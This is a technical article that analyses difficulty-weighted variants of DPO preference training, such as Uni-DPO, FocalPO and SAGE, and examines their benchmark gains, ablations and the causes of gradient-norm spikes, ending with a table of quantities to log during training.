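The Uni-DPO paper argues that the method's advantage grows with model size, because its gain over the baseline is 8.3 points for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger. However, DPO's gain over the baseline grows more, from 0.9 points to 12.4, so Uni-DPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.3. Its lead over SimPO also shrinks, from 3.9 points to 3.1.

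Two of the eight benchmarks are also very small, with 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 40 in AMC 2023. For the smaller model, Uni-DPO solved two more AIME problems and four more AMC problems than SimPO, and these six problems account for more than half of the 3.9-point lead.

### How much of the gain comes from the focal weight

The gains above come from the whole method. Peng and colleagues also removed one component at a time to see what each contributes. Each cell again gives the length-controlled win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

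| Version | Llama-3 8B Base | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full Uni-DPO | 23.8 / 23.9 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Without quality weight | 19.7 / 22.8 | 44.7 / 36.1 |
| Without performance weight | 22.1 / 21.4 | 44.2 / 37.0 |
| Without length normalisation | 5.2 / 2.7 | 47.0 / 38.4 |
| Without likelihood term | 22.4 / 23.3 | 46.2 / 37.6 |

The performance weight, the focal part of the method, adds 1.7 and 2.5 points for the base model and 3.0 and 0.3 points for the instruction-tuned one. The base model's gains are a small share of the total lead over DPO, about eight points on each benchmark. On SedarEval, removing the weight raised the base model's score from 38.5 to 40.5.

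Some of the one- or two-point differences in these scores may be noise, judging by the effect of removing the likelihood term. Its removal lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.4 and 1.0 points, although the term is so small that removing it should barely matter early in training. For a 200-token response, it pushes up the chosen log-probability with a coefficient of 0.001/200, or 0.000005. With β = 2.5, a combined weight of 0.14 and a pair coefficient of 0.5, even a length-normalised preference term has a coefficient of about 0.0009, more than a hundred times as large.

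Without length normalisation, the base model scored slightly below the 5.7 and 3.3 it had before preference training. A likely reason is that the weight saturates. If two responses of 200 and 240 tokens both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 40. At β = 2.5 this gives u = 100 or u = −100, so the weight is essentially 0 or 1, depending on which response is shorter. Saturation does not explain why the instruction-tuned model did equally well without normalisation.

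Peng and colleagues recommend γ between 1 and 5 and τ between 0.5 and 2, and use γ = 3 throughout. They found that the best τ rises with γ, and the formula helps to explain why. The performance weight falls to one half at u = τ when γ = 1, at u = τ − 1.35 when γ = 3, and at u = τ − 1.91 when γ = 5. A larger γ therefore down-weights pairs at a lower margin, and a larger τ offsets this. Their sensitivity plots use Arena-Hard scores, so tuning on that benchmark may account for part of the gain on it.

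### FocalPO: favouring correctly ranked pairs

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, even though its gradient emphasises them. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that training should give these pairs less weight. At γ = 0.05, their factor p^γ lowers the weight very gently, reaching one half only when p is about one in a million.

Liu and colleagues trained two models for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs. Mistral-Base 7B was trained on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from several language models and labels from GPT-4. Llama-3-Instruct 8B was trained on its own responses, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. For Llama, they tried four learning rates with each algorithm and kept the best result. They did not tune γ.

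| Model and measure | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

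FocalPO beats DPO in all six rows. The only large gain is the 6.5-point length-controlled gain on Llama. The others range from 0.7 to 2.3 points, and SimPO has a higher raw win rate than FocalPO on Mistral.

FocalPO's 6.5-point gain in length-controlled win rate is surprising for such a weak factor. When its coefficients are scaled to match plain DPO's at p = 0.5, they are about 15% lower for a pair at p = 0.1 and about 6% higher for a pair at p = 0.9. The raw win rate on Llama rose by only 2.3 points, so much of the length-controlled gain probably reflects shorter answers. The factor could have shortened the answers, but so could a difference in the learning rate that each method's search selected.

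### The test of emphasis on misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis. They trained one model with the factor (1 − p)^γ at γ = 1, which favours misranked pairs, and another with p^γ at γ = 0.05, which favours correctly ranked pairs. Both models used the same learning rate, while DPO used its official settings. The first model scored below DPO and the second scored above it, which they take as support for emphasising correctly ranked pairs.

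The hard factor also changes DPO's weighting much more than the easy factor does. DPO gives a pair at p = 0.1 nine times the gradient weight of a pair at p = 0.9. When the gradient flows through the factor, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, the hard factor multiplies that ratio by 5.8, while the easy factor divides it by only 1.25. On a logarithmic scale, the hard factor's change is nearly eight times as large.

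Matching the strengths by this measure would require one of two changes:

- With the easy factor at γ = 0.05, the hard factor would need γ of about 0.15.
- With the hard factor at γ = 1, the easy factor would need γ of about 0.30.

A hard factor at 0.15 might have matched or beaten DPO, and an easy factor at 0.30 might have done worse. A fair test would also tune β and the learning rate for each version, because the hard factor can shift the optimum in much the same way as a larger β. The experiment is evidence against one fairly strong setting of the hard factor, but it does not show that every increase in the weight on misranked pairs is harmful.

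### DynamicFocalPO: from easy pairs to hard ones

In *DynamicFocalPO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed weighting factor is suboptimal because the model's capacity to learn changes as it trains. Their method, which draws on curriculum learning, initially concentrates on correctly ranked pairs and gradually brings in harder ones. They report that it outperforms both DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with the same two base models that Liu and colleagues used.

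As an illustration, a simple schedule of this kind would start FocalPO's factor at a larger γ and reduce γ to zero. At γ = 0.30, a pair at p = 0.1 has 1.5 times the coefficient of a pair at p = 0.9. The ratio is 4.3 at γ = 0.15 and 9 at γ = 0, the same as in plain DPO. Emphasis on hard pairs would therefore increase during training without exceeding DPO's.

A schedule that lowers γ during training sets it highest at the start, when the margins, which all begin at zero, differ least between pairs. If γ falls before the margins have spread out, which could easily happen at β = 0.01, the result will hardly differ from plain DPO. The speed of the schedule therefore matters as much as the starting value of γ.

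Zhou and colleagues also argue theoretically that the schedule provides "adaptive entropy regularization" and "selective gradient suppression". Gradient suppression follows from a factor that shrinks the gradient on misranked pairs early and restores it later. The entropy claim is less straightforward, because FocalPO's factor moves the optimum towards greater confidence when labels are noisy. Changing γ over time would change the size of that shift but not its direction.

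*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) amplifies gradients on misranked pairs and suppresses them on correctly ranked ones, which is the opposite of training on easy pairs early. It too reports better alignment.

### Weights that peak at the decision boundary

A weight can also favour pairs of intermediate difficulty over both extremes. Bai, Zeng and Zhu (2026), in *Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary*, train a model that answers questions about medical images. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by

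w = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

This weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. Here p is the starting model's pass rate on a question, not the probability that DPO assigns to a label. The developers measure it by sampling several answers to each question and counting how many are correct.

The procedure has three steps:

1. They keep only questions with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, on the grounds that the model has mastered the easier ones and learns mostly noise from those beyond its reach.
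2. For each question, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, choosing the two that share the longest opening. The answers then differ only after the point where the reasoning goes wrong.
3. They train on these pairs with the weighted loss.

Since the pass rates stay between 0.2 and 0.8, the weights stay between 0.4 and 1, a much narrower range than that of a strong focal factor. Selecting questions therefore concentrates training more than weighting them does. Bai and colleagues report that 16 samples per question select nearly the same set as 128. The weight is noisier, because with 16 samples the estimate of a true pass rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, and an error of that size lowers the weight from 1 to 0.75.

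The weight stays fixed during training and depends only on the question, so swapping the two answers would not change it. Because of this symmetry, the weight does not move the optimum when labels are noisy. Noise should also matter less here than in chat data, because a verified correct answer determines each label.

Putting DPO's own p into the same formula would give a different method. With a detached weight, the pair coefficient would be 0.18 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.02 at p = 0.9. The hard pair's coefficient would still be 9 times the easy pair's, as in plain DPO, but both would lose influence relative to pairs at p = 0.5. At the start of training, the weight would be 1 for every pair.

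Bai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 61.2% across six medical benchmarks. Their framework includes a second stage of reinforcement learning, so this result does not show what the weight contributes.

### Focal loss in a reward model

The focal factor applies equally well to a separate reward model, which has no reference policy and outputs a score directly. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, train such a model with the loss

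L = −w_m · (1 − p)^γ · log p, with p = σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/T)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and T is a temperature. The weight w_m grows with the square root of how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, so a preference three times as strong gets 1.7 times the weight. As in Uni-DPO, one factor reflects the strength of the preference and the other the model's current performance. A further term in the loss, unrelated to difficulty, stops the network from relying on only one of its three ways of summarising a response.

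Miao and colleagues trained on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models choose the better response, while two simpler designs each scored 67.3. All three used the same loss, so the 3.8-point difference reflects AdaJudge's architecture and is not evidence for the focal factor.

Focal loss emphasises training pairs that the model ranks badly, and these need not resemble the comparisons that a benchmark's designers consider hard. For example, with the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard subset was 21.1, well below the 34.7 of the simplest design, although AdaJudge scored higher overall.

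### Comparing the methods

| Method | Shape of the weight | Source of difficulty | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-DPO, Peng and colleagues | Falls as the policy's ranking improves; rises with the reward gap | Policy's length-normalised ranking, plus external scores | Over DPO: 3.5 to 8.3 points length-controlled, 4.7 to 8.0 on Arena-Hard |
| FocalPO, Liu and colleagues | Rises slightly with p | DPO margin | Over DPO: 1.9 to 6.5 points length-controlled, 0.7 to 1.5 on Arena-Hard |
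| DynamicFocalPO, Zhou and colleagues | Favours correctly ranked pairs first, then admits harder ones | The model's ranking of the pair, as training proceeds | Higher than DPO and FocalPO on both benchmarks |
| Boundary weighting, Bai and colleagues | Peaks at a pass rate of 0.5 | Starting model's pass rate on the question | 61.2% average accuracy for the full framework |
| AdaJudge, Miao and colleagues | Falls as p rises; rises with preference strength | Reward model's own score difference | None attributable to the loss |

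The gains in different rows are not directly comparable. For SimPO on Llama-3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM labels, Peng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 41.2, while Liu and colleagues report 53.7. Peng and colleagues re-evaluated SimPO's public model because the original scores came from an older, incompatible version of the AlpacaEval software. The difference in versions may account for much of the 12.5-point gap, which is larger than any gain over DPO in the table.

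Uni-DPO and FocalPO also conflict less than their descriptions suggest, because they define a correctly ranked pair differently and can therefore favour the same pair. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training moves the average log-probability per token from the reference policy's −1.4 to −1.3 for the chosen response, and from −1.0 to −1.1 for the rejected one. The log-ratio gap is then 40, so at β = 0.01 the margin is 0.4 and p is 0.60. FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked, and so easy, and gives it slightly more weight than it had at the start. But the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability, so Uni-DPO treats the pair as hard. With the settings used earlier, its performance weight is 0.49, more than five times that of a pair that the starting model ranked well.

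## Why gradient norms spike

Peng and colleagues saw unstable gradient norms when they applied a focal factor directly to the DPO loss, although such a factor barely raises any pair's coefficient above plain DPO's. Writing one pair's gradient norm as a product shows where else a spike could come from. For a pair with a detached weight w,

‖∇(wL)‖ = w · (1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

Here ∇m is the margin gradient, the list of the margin's derivatives with respect to every parameter. It equals β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. For a batch of B pairs, the norm in a training log is

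‖(1/B) · Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)∇mᵢ‖

In plain DPO, the coefficient can at most double from its starting value. Late in training, when the typical coefficient may have fallen to 0.1, a batch with unusually many misranked pairs can still have a noticeably larger gradient norm than nearby batches. But a spike to more than about twice the norm at the start of training requires a larger margin gradient, an unbounded weight, or a batch in which the pairs' gradients cancel less than usual.

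Gradient spikes matter because their effects outlast the step on which they occur. *GradientStabilizer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes rare but extreme spikes as a frequent trigger of instability, because they cause oversized updates and corrupt the optimiser's state. Adam, for example, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size. If a parameter's gradient has been constant and is 100 times as large on one step, that step's update is about 3.3 times the normal size with Adam's usual settings. Fifty steps later, updates are only a third of the normal size, because the spike still inflates the running average.

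### The margin gradient grows with length

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expresses the log-ratio gap as a sum over tokens, in which terms from the chosen response are added and terms from the rejected one are subtracted. The margin gradient is a sum of the same form, with one vector per token.

How fast this sum grows depends on the directions of the token gradients. If T token gradients have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, their sum is √T times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way once the signs for rejected tokens are reversed, it is T times as long. A pair with 1,600 tokens in its two responses would then have a margin gradient between 4 and 16 times as long as that of a pair with 100 tokens.

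Even slight alignment matters in long responses. If the average cosine between token gradients is ρ, the length of the sum is

g · √[T + T(T − 1)ρ]

where g is the length of one token's gradient. With 1,000 tokens and an average cosine of only 0.01, the sum is 3.3 times as long as it would be with perpendicular gradients. Repetitive text is a likely source of such alignment, because similar tokens in similar contexts call for similar parameter changes.

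Tokens in a shared opening do not contribute to the margin gradient. If both responses begin with the same 300 tokens, those tokens have identical log-probabilities and their gradients cancel exactly. Two 400-token responses that diverge after token 300 have only 200 tokens in the gradient sum, compared with 800 for two that differ from the first token. Response length alone can therefore be a poor guide to the gradient's size.

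### Improbable responses and the 1/π claim

Several papers trace DPO's instability to rejected responses whose probability is already tiny. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is

β(1 − p) / π(y⁻ | x)

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-Properties* that this derivative goes to infinity as the probability approaches zero, if β is below 1. The coefficient 1 − p also shrinks, but too slowly to compensate. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) contains the same limit.

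Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, go further and claim that the norm of the gradient with respect to the model's parameters becomes extremely large. They start from the identity

∇log π(y⁻ | x) = ∇π(y⁻ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)

and point to the small denominator. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has a milder version of this argument, in which a low probability enhances the update.

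The numerator is also small when a token's probability is small. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π). When π is one in a million, this derivative is about one millionth and the factor 1/π is a million, so their product is about 1.

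Comparing two one-token responses to the same prompt makes this exact. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the log-ratio gap:

Δ = z⁺ − z⁻ + a constant

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the two tokens' logits. The derivative of Δ is 1 for the chosen token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's, and 0 for every other logit. The gradient therefore has norm √2, whatever the probabilities are. Including the other factors, the loss gradient has norm √2 · β(1 − p), which shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

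Suppose both tokens start with a probability of 0.3, β is 0.1, and training lowers the rejected token's probability without changing the chosen token's.

| Rejected token's probability | Derivative with respect to that probability | Gradient norm with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.071 |
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
| 0.0003 | 111 | 0.047 |
| 0.0000003 | 66,900 | 0.028 |

The derivative with respect to the probability grows about 400,000-fold, while the gradient norm with respect to the logits falls by more than half. The logit gradient norm is the relevant measure because the optimiser changes the parameters, which affect probabilities only through the logits.

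Gradient norms do not grow in proportion to 1/π. An ordinary response with a log-probability of −200 has a 1/π of about 7 × 10⁸⁶, and if gradient norms scaled with that value, DPO could not take even its first step.

Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix, where they repeat the calculation for logits. They find that token gradients from the chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale, and that DPO may not cause numerical instability at a single token. They maintain that the problem still affects whole responses. In their toy experiment, which uses a three-layer network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the derivative with respect to the rejected probability rises sharply. But that experiment tracks derivatives with respect to probabilities, so it does not show a spike in the parameter gradient.

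### What low probability does change

Improbable tokens do have larger gradients, up to a limit. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that one token's gradient norm lies between two multiples of 1 − π. For the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logits, the bounds are

√[N/(N − 1)] · (1 − π) and √2 · (1 − π)

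where N is the size of the vocabulary. For earlier layers, the bounds also include constants for how strongly each layer stretches or shrinks the signal.

The factor 1 − π, where π is a token's probability, rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If training lowers the probabilities of all the tokens in a rejected response by this much, their gradients could grow about ninefold, which is enough for a spike. Lowering the probabilities further, from 0.1 towards zero, can add only another 11% to this factor.

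Yang and colleagues also measured gradient norms over all parameters while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, and found them roughly proportional to 1 − π. They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Updating only the least probable tokens changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating the high-probability tokens themselves did. So a few improbable tokens can dominate an update even though each token's gradient is bounded.

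*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also found that low-probability tokens had much larger gradients, but only while the policy stayed close to the one that had generated the responses. When the policy moved further away, high-probability tokens dominated, because GRPO's clipping removed most of the contribution from low-probability tokens. DPO does not clip individual tokens this way, so the same reversal may not occur in DPO.

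For responses longer than one token, the exact cancellation in Δ applies only where the two responses first differ. After that, each token has its own context and its own logits. With T differing tokens, the gradient of Δ with respect to all these logits has a norm of at most √(2T), or about 28 for 400 tokens. The norm of the parameter gradient also depends on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters in each layer. If that sensitivity increases during training, the norm can grow even when response length and token probabilities stay the same.

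InfoPO, Xiao and colleagues' method, may therefore help for a reason other than the one they give. It multiplies the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability by π/π_ref. If that response becomes a thousand times less probable, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.001. In DPO with β = 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response, the corresponding coefficient falls only from 0.5 to 0.33. InfoPO stops lowering the probability of rejected responses much sooner than DPO does. This could protect chosen responses that share tokens with them, even though DPO's gradient never explodes.

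The chosen and rejected gradients can also differ in size. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes unstable learning to this imbalance.

### Which factor varies more

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the variance of the batch gradient into two parts. If the coefficient c = 1 − p varies independently of the log-ratio gap's gradient v = ∇Δ, the variance is proportional to

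E[c]² · Var[v] + E[‖v‖²] · Var[c]

where Var[v] is the total variance over all parameters. Differences between the pairs' gradient vectors drive the first term, and differences in their coefficients drive the second.

In plain DPO the first term will usually be much larger. Suppose half the pairs have a coefficient of 0.4 and half have 0.6, and the average of v is much shorter than the individual vectors. The first term is then about 25 times the second. With a detached focal factor at γ = 2, the coefficients become 0.064 and 0.216, and the ratio falls to about 3.4. Focal weighting therefore makes differences in p matter about seven times as much for gradient noise here, even though no pair's coefficient exceeds 1.

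Li and colleagues also trained a standard DPO model on UltraFeedback and recorded gradient norms for individual pairs. They grouped the pairs by prompt complexity and by the gap between a judge's scores for the two responses. They measured complexity by sampling several responses to each prompt and calculating how much their perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is) varied. The variance of the gradient norm was 5.4 times as large in the group highest on both measures as in the group lowest on both. The standard deviation was only 2.3 times as large, so these two kinds of difficulty explain moderate noise better than they explain extreme spikes.

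The role of the score gap is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that similar responses make the coefficient swing between 0 and 1 because their margins stay near zero, but a margin near zero gives a coefficient near 0.5. In their measurements, variance also rises with the score gap, the opposite of what they predict, unless their "high" group means the most ambiguous pairs. If it means the clearest pairs, the length argument could explain the rise, because responses that differ more in quality may also share less text, so fewer of their token gradients cancel.

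### Weights without a ceiling

Unlike the focal factor, some weights have no upper limit. For example, a weight of e^(−m) is 1 at a margin of zero, about 100 at a margin of −4.6 and about 22,000 at a margin of −10. The pair coefficient barely changes between the last two margins, so the weight alone makes the gradient about 220 times as large. The weight in MADPO, a margin-adaptive variant of DPO, can also become extremely large.

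An unbounded weight is especially risky with noisy labels. A mislabelled pair tends to become more misranked as the policy improves on similar pairs, so its weight can keep growing until that single pair dominates the gradient update.

### Rescaled weights concentrate the batch

Developers often rescale weights to average 1 within each batch, which stops the weighting from changing the overall size of the updates. Rescaling also removes the focal factor's upper limit of 1, so one pair's weight can approach 64 in a batch of 64.

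Consider 63 pairs at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.1, with a detached focal factor at γ = 2.

- The easy pairs have a factor of 0.01 each, and the hard pair has a factor of 0.81.
- The factors sum to 1.44 and average 0.0225.
- After rescaling, the hard pair has a weight of 36 and each easy pair a weight of 0.44.
- The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.44² / 0.6624, or about 3.1.

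The batch of 64 pairs therefore has an effective size of about 3 equally weighted pairs. Multiplying the weights by DPO's own coefficients reduces the effective size to 1.2. Without any focal factor, DPO's coefficients alone give an effective size of 36.

The next table shows how this affects the gradient norm, assuming the margin gradients are mutually perpendicular and equal in length. The norms are in units of that length.

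| Loss | Norm for 64 easy pairs | Norm for 63 easy pairs and one hard pair | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.0125 | 0.0188 | 1.5 times |
| Detached focal factor, γ = 2 | 0.000125 | 0.0114 | 91 times |
| Same factor, rescaled to average one | 0.0125 | 0.506 | 41 times |

One hard pair barely changes the gradient norm in plain DPO but causes a large relative jump with either focal version. The unscaled factor gives the largest relative jump because its normal gradient is small, yet its norm on the spike step remains below plain DPO's. Rescaling raises the spike to 27 times plain DPO's norm for the same batch. Adam responds mainly to relative jumps, so even the bounded factor can disturb training. This may partly explain what Peng and colleagues saw.

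The weight is most concentrated when hard pairs are rare. With eight hard pairs in the batch instead of one, each has a weight of 7.4, and the effective sample size rises to about 9. A pair's influence therefore depends heavily on which other pairs are in its batch.

Rescaling concentrates the gradient under only some weighting schemes. Zhu and colleagues also require their token weights to average one, but their theoretical weights shrink as the gradient norm or the chance of a wrong label grows. The constraint then shifts weight towards tokens with smaller gradients.

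### Aligned gradients

Pairs can also add up to a spike without any change in their individual norms. If B gradients have equal length and an average cosine of ρ, their mean has a length of

√[1/B + (1 − 1/B)ρ]

times the length of one gradient. With 64 pairs, this is 0.125 when the gradients are perpendicular. An average cosine of just 0.05 doubles it, and one of 0.25 quadruples it. In a batch of 16, doubling takes an average cosine of 0.2.

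Gradients could align in this way if a batch contains near-duplicate prompts or if all its chosen responses share a feature such as greater length. Shuffling makes such batches less likely, but data sorted by topic or difficulty can produce them repeatedly.

### SAGE's measurements of curvature and spikes

In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute spikes to curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Their method, SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), tries to select pairs with a strong gradient signal and low curvature. They train with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. NCA treats each response as its own yes-or-no classification, so it can push each response's log-ratio up or down separately, whereas DPO depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

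The training data are 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions, one correct and one incorrect. SAGE works in repeated rounds:

1. It draws a pool of pairs from easy, medium and hard groups, which a judge model has labelled in advance. The easy share falls from 90% to 40% over training.
2. It scores each pair under the current policy, which takes only a forward pass.
3. It trains on the highest-scoring pairs and skips the rest. The share it keeps falls from 100% to 40%.

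The score of a pair is

s = (1/L) · Σ (1 − p)² / [p(1 − p) + ε]

The sum runs over the two responses, and L is their total number of tokens. For each response, p is the probability of the correct classification, computed from β times the response's log-ratio. With −log p treated as a function of that scaled log-ratio, the numerator is its squared gradient and p(1 − p) is its curvature. The small damping constant ε prevents division by zero.

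Wu and colleagues acknowledge that p(1 − p) cannot by itself explain a spike in the parameter gradient, so they measured each pair's curvature, meaning how sharply its loss curves along its own gradient direction. They did this at steps 50, 150 and 250 of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and compared the quarter of pairs with the highest curvature to the pairs that SAGE keeps. They counted a step as a spike if its gradient norm exceeded twice the running median over 20 steps. High-curvature pairs coincided with spikes in 21% of the steps they took part in, compared with 5% for the pairs SAGE keeps.

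This is a large difference, but it does not show that curvature causes the spikes. For a loss of the form −log σ(m), the curvature along the gradient direction is

p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖² − (1 − p) · (curvature of m in that direction)

The first term contains the squared norm of the margin gradient. At the same p, tripling the norm of the margin gradient triples the norm of the loss gradient and multiplies this part of the curvature by nine. NCA combines several terms of this form, so it has the same property. A long pair can therefore land in the high-curvature group and produce spikes simply because it is long.

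Batching is another problem for the comparison. Wu and colleagues use batches of 16, and a random batch of that size has a 99% chance of containing at least one pair from the top quarter. If both percentages came from the same run with random batches, nearly every step would include pairs from both groups, and the rates could hardly differ so much. The percentages may instead come from different runs, in which case other effects of selection could contribute to the gap.

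### SAGE's accuracy results

With five random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAGE averaged 37.3% over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for training on all the pairs and 35.3% for training on a random subset the same size as SAGE's. The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 0.8 points, and a paired test of SAGE against full-data training gave a p-value of about 0.008. This is good evidence that SAGE's selection helps on this model and dataset.

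SAGE also scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than full-data training in single runs on three other models. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the most, but nearly three-quarters of its gain came from two benchmarks with only 70 problems in total.

An ablation on the smallest model changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each change lost on two of the four benchmarks.

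| Change | Minerva | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty-based pools | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| No selection by score | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| No gradient term in the score | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| No curvature term in the score | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that spikes returned when they removed the curvature term, and they call this causal confirmation of their explanation. However, they ran each configuration only once, on benchmarks where results varied by about one point between seeds. The formula shows that the curvature term does something different from what its name suggests.

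### Does curvature explain SAGE's results?

With negligible damping, the score for one response simplifies to

(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p

This falls steadily as p rises, and so does the loss −log p, so the score ranks single responses in the same order as their loss does. Differentiating the full formula shows that this holds for any amount of damping.

| p | Curvature p(1 − p) | Score | Loss |
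|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A response at p = 0.5 has the highest curvature in the table but still scores nine times as high as one at p = 0.9. Ranking by this score therefore discards the easiest responses first, rather than the uncertain ones, even though the score penalises curvature.

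The numerator (1 − p)² also ranks single responses in the same order, so removing the curvature term changes nothing at that level. Any effect must come from adding the scores of two responses and dividing by their length. Two hypothetical pairs illustrate the addition:

| Probabilities for the two responses | Sum of −log p | Sum of (1 − p)² | Score before dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 4.62 | 0.98 | 99 |
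| 0.10 and 0.10 | 4.61 | 1.62 | 18 |

The two pairs have almost the same total loss. The second ranks higher without the curvature term, but the first ranks much higher with it. The curvature term therefore favours pairs with one extremely misclassified response over pairs with two moderately misclassified ones.

Dividing by length can reverse the order again. If the first pair has 6,000 tokens and the second has 1,000, their final scores are 0.0165 and 0.018. Because margin gradients grow with length, a bias towards shorter pairs would by itself make training smoother. The size of this bias is uncertain because longer responses can also have more extreme log-ratios, and so higher scores before the division. Comparing the lengths of selected and rejected pairs would help measure it.

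The closest available test is a baseline that ranks pairs by their current NCA loss and keeps the same share of them as SAGE does. In a single run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this baseline averaged 36.3%, compared with 37.5% for SAGE and 36.0% for full-data training. But about two-thirds of SAGE's lead over the baseline came from one extra problem solved on each of the two smallest benchmarks. A more informative baseline would rank pairs by loss divided by length, which would separate the effect of length from that of the curvature term.

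### What to log

Identifying which of these causes produced a spike requires more than a single gradient norm. Most of the other quantities require little extra compute, because the training code already calculates them in the forward pass.

| Possible cause | Quantity to log | Sign on a spike step |
|---|---|---|
| Many misranked pairs | Average of 1 − p | It jumps, and the norm stays below about twice its level at the start of training |
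| Long responses | Number of tokens after any shared opening | One or more pairs are much longer than usual |
| Improbable tokens | Average of 1 − π over tokens | It rises while lengths stay the same |
| Extreme or concentrated weights | Largest weight after rescaling, and effective sample size | The largest weight approaches the batch size, or the effective size approaches 1 |
| Aligned gradients | Norm of the batch gradient divided by the average norm of its pairs | The ratio is higher than concentration can explain |
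| Another term in the loss | Gradient norm of each term separately | A term other than the preference loss dominates |

Concentration can also raise the alignment ratio. In the 64-pair example with rescaled weights, the ratio is 0.92 even though all the gradients are perpendicular, because one pair supplies nearly all of the total. The two effects can be separated by calculating an effective sample size from the pairs' gradient norms instead of their weights. For perpendicular gradients, the ratio equals one divided by the square root of this size. Here the effective size is 1.18, which gives 0.92, so concentration explains the whole ratio. If 64 gradients of equal length had a ratio of 0.5, they would be aligned, since perpendicular gradients would give 0.125.

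Measuring individual gradient norms takes a lot of computation because each pair needs its own backward pass. Zhu and colleagues avoid similar computation for tokens by ranking their log-probabilities, which a forward pass provides, but such a proxy misses changes in the network's sensitivity. A practical compromise is to measure pairs individually only when the batch's gradient norm exceeds twice its running median. Dividing each pair's norm by w(1 − p) then gives its margin gradient norm. If the margin gradient norm has grown while lengths and token probabilities have not, the network has probably become more sensitive.

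The measurement should be taken before the optimiser applies the update. Wu and colleagues found that pairs' scores early in training had a rank correlation below 0.5 with their scores late in training, so measuring on a later checkpoint may identify the wrong pairs.

Measuring the gradient norm of each loss term separately matters whenever developers add a penalty or a likelihood term. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DRO-V, a method for training on a fixed set of responses, had a gradient norm of 21 without its regularisation term, and 131 and 257 at two increasing strengths of that term. With the term included, the total norm mostly reflected the regulariser.

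The same approach works within the preference loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, rewrite DPO's gradient as a detached weight multiplying separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses, so developers can log a norm for each term. For PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, they logged cosines as well as norms. PPO's updates had almost no effect on the probability of the final model's responses. The norms were substantial but the cosines were close to zero, so the updates had little effect because of their direction rather than their size.

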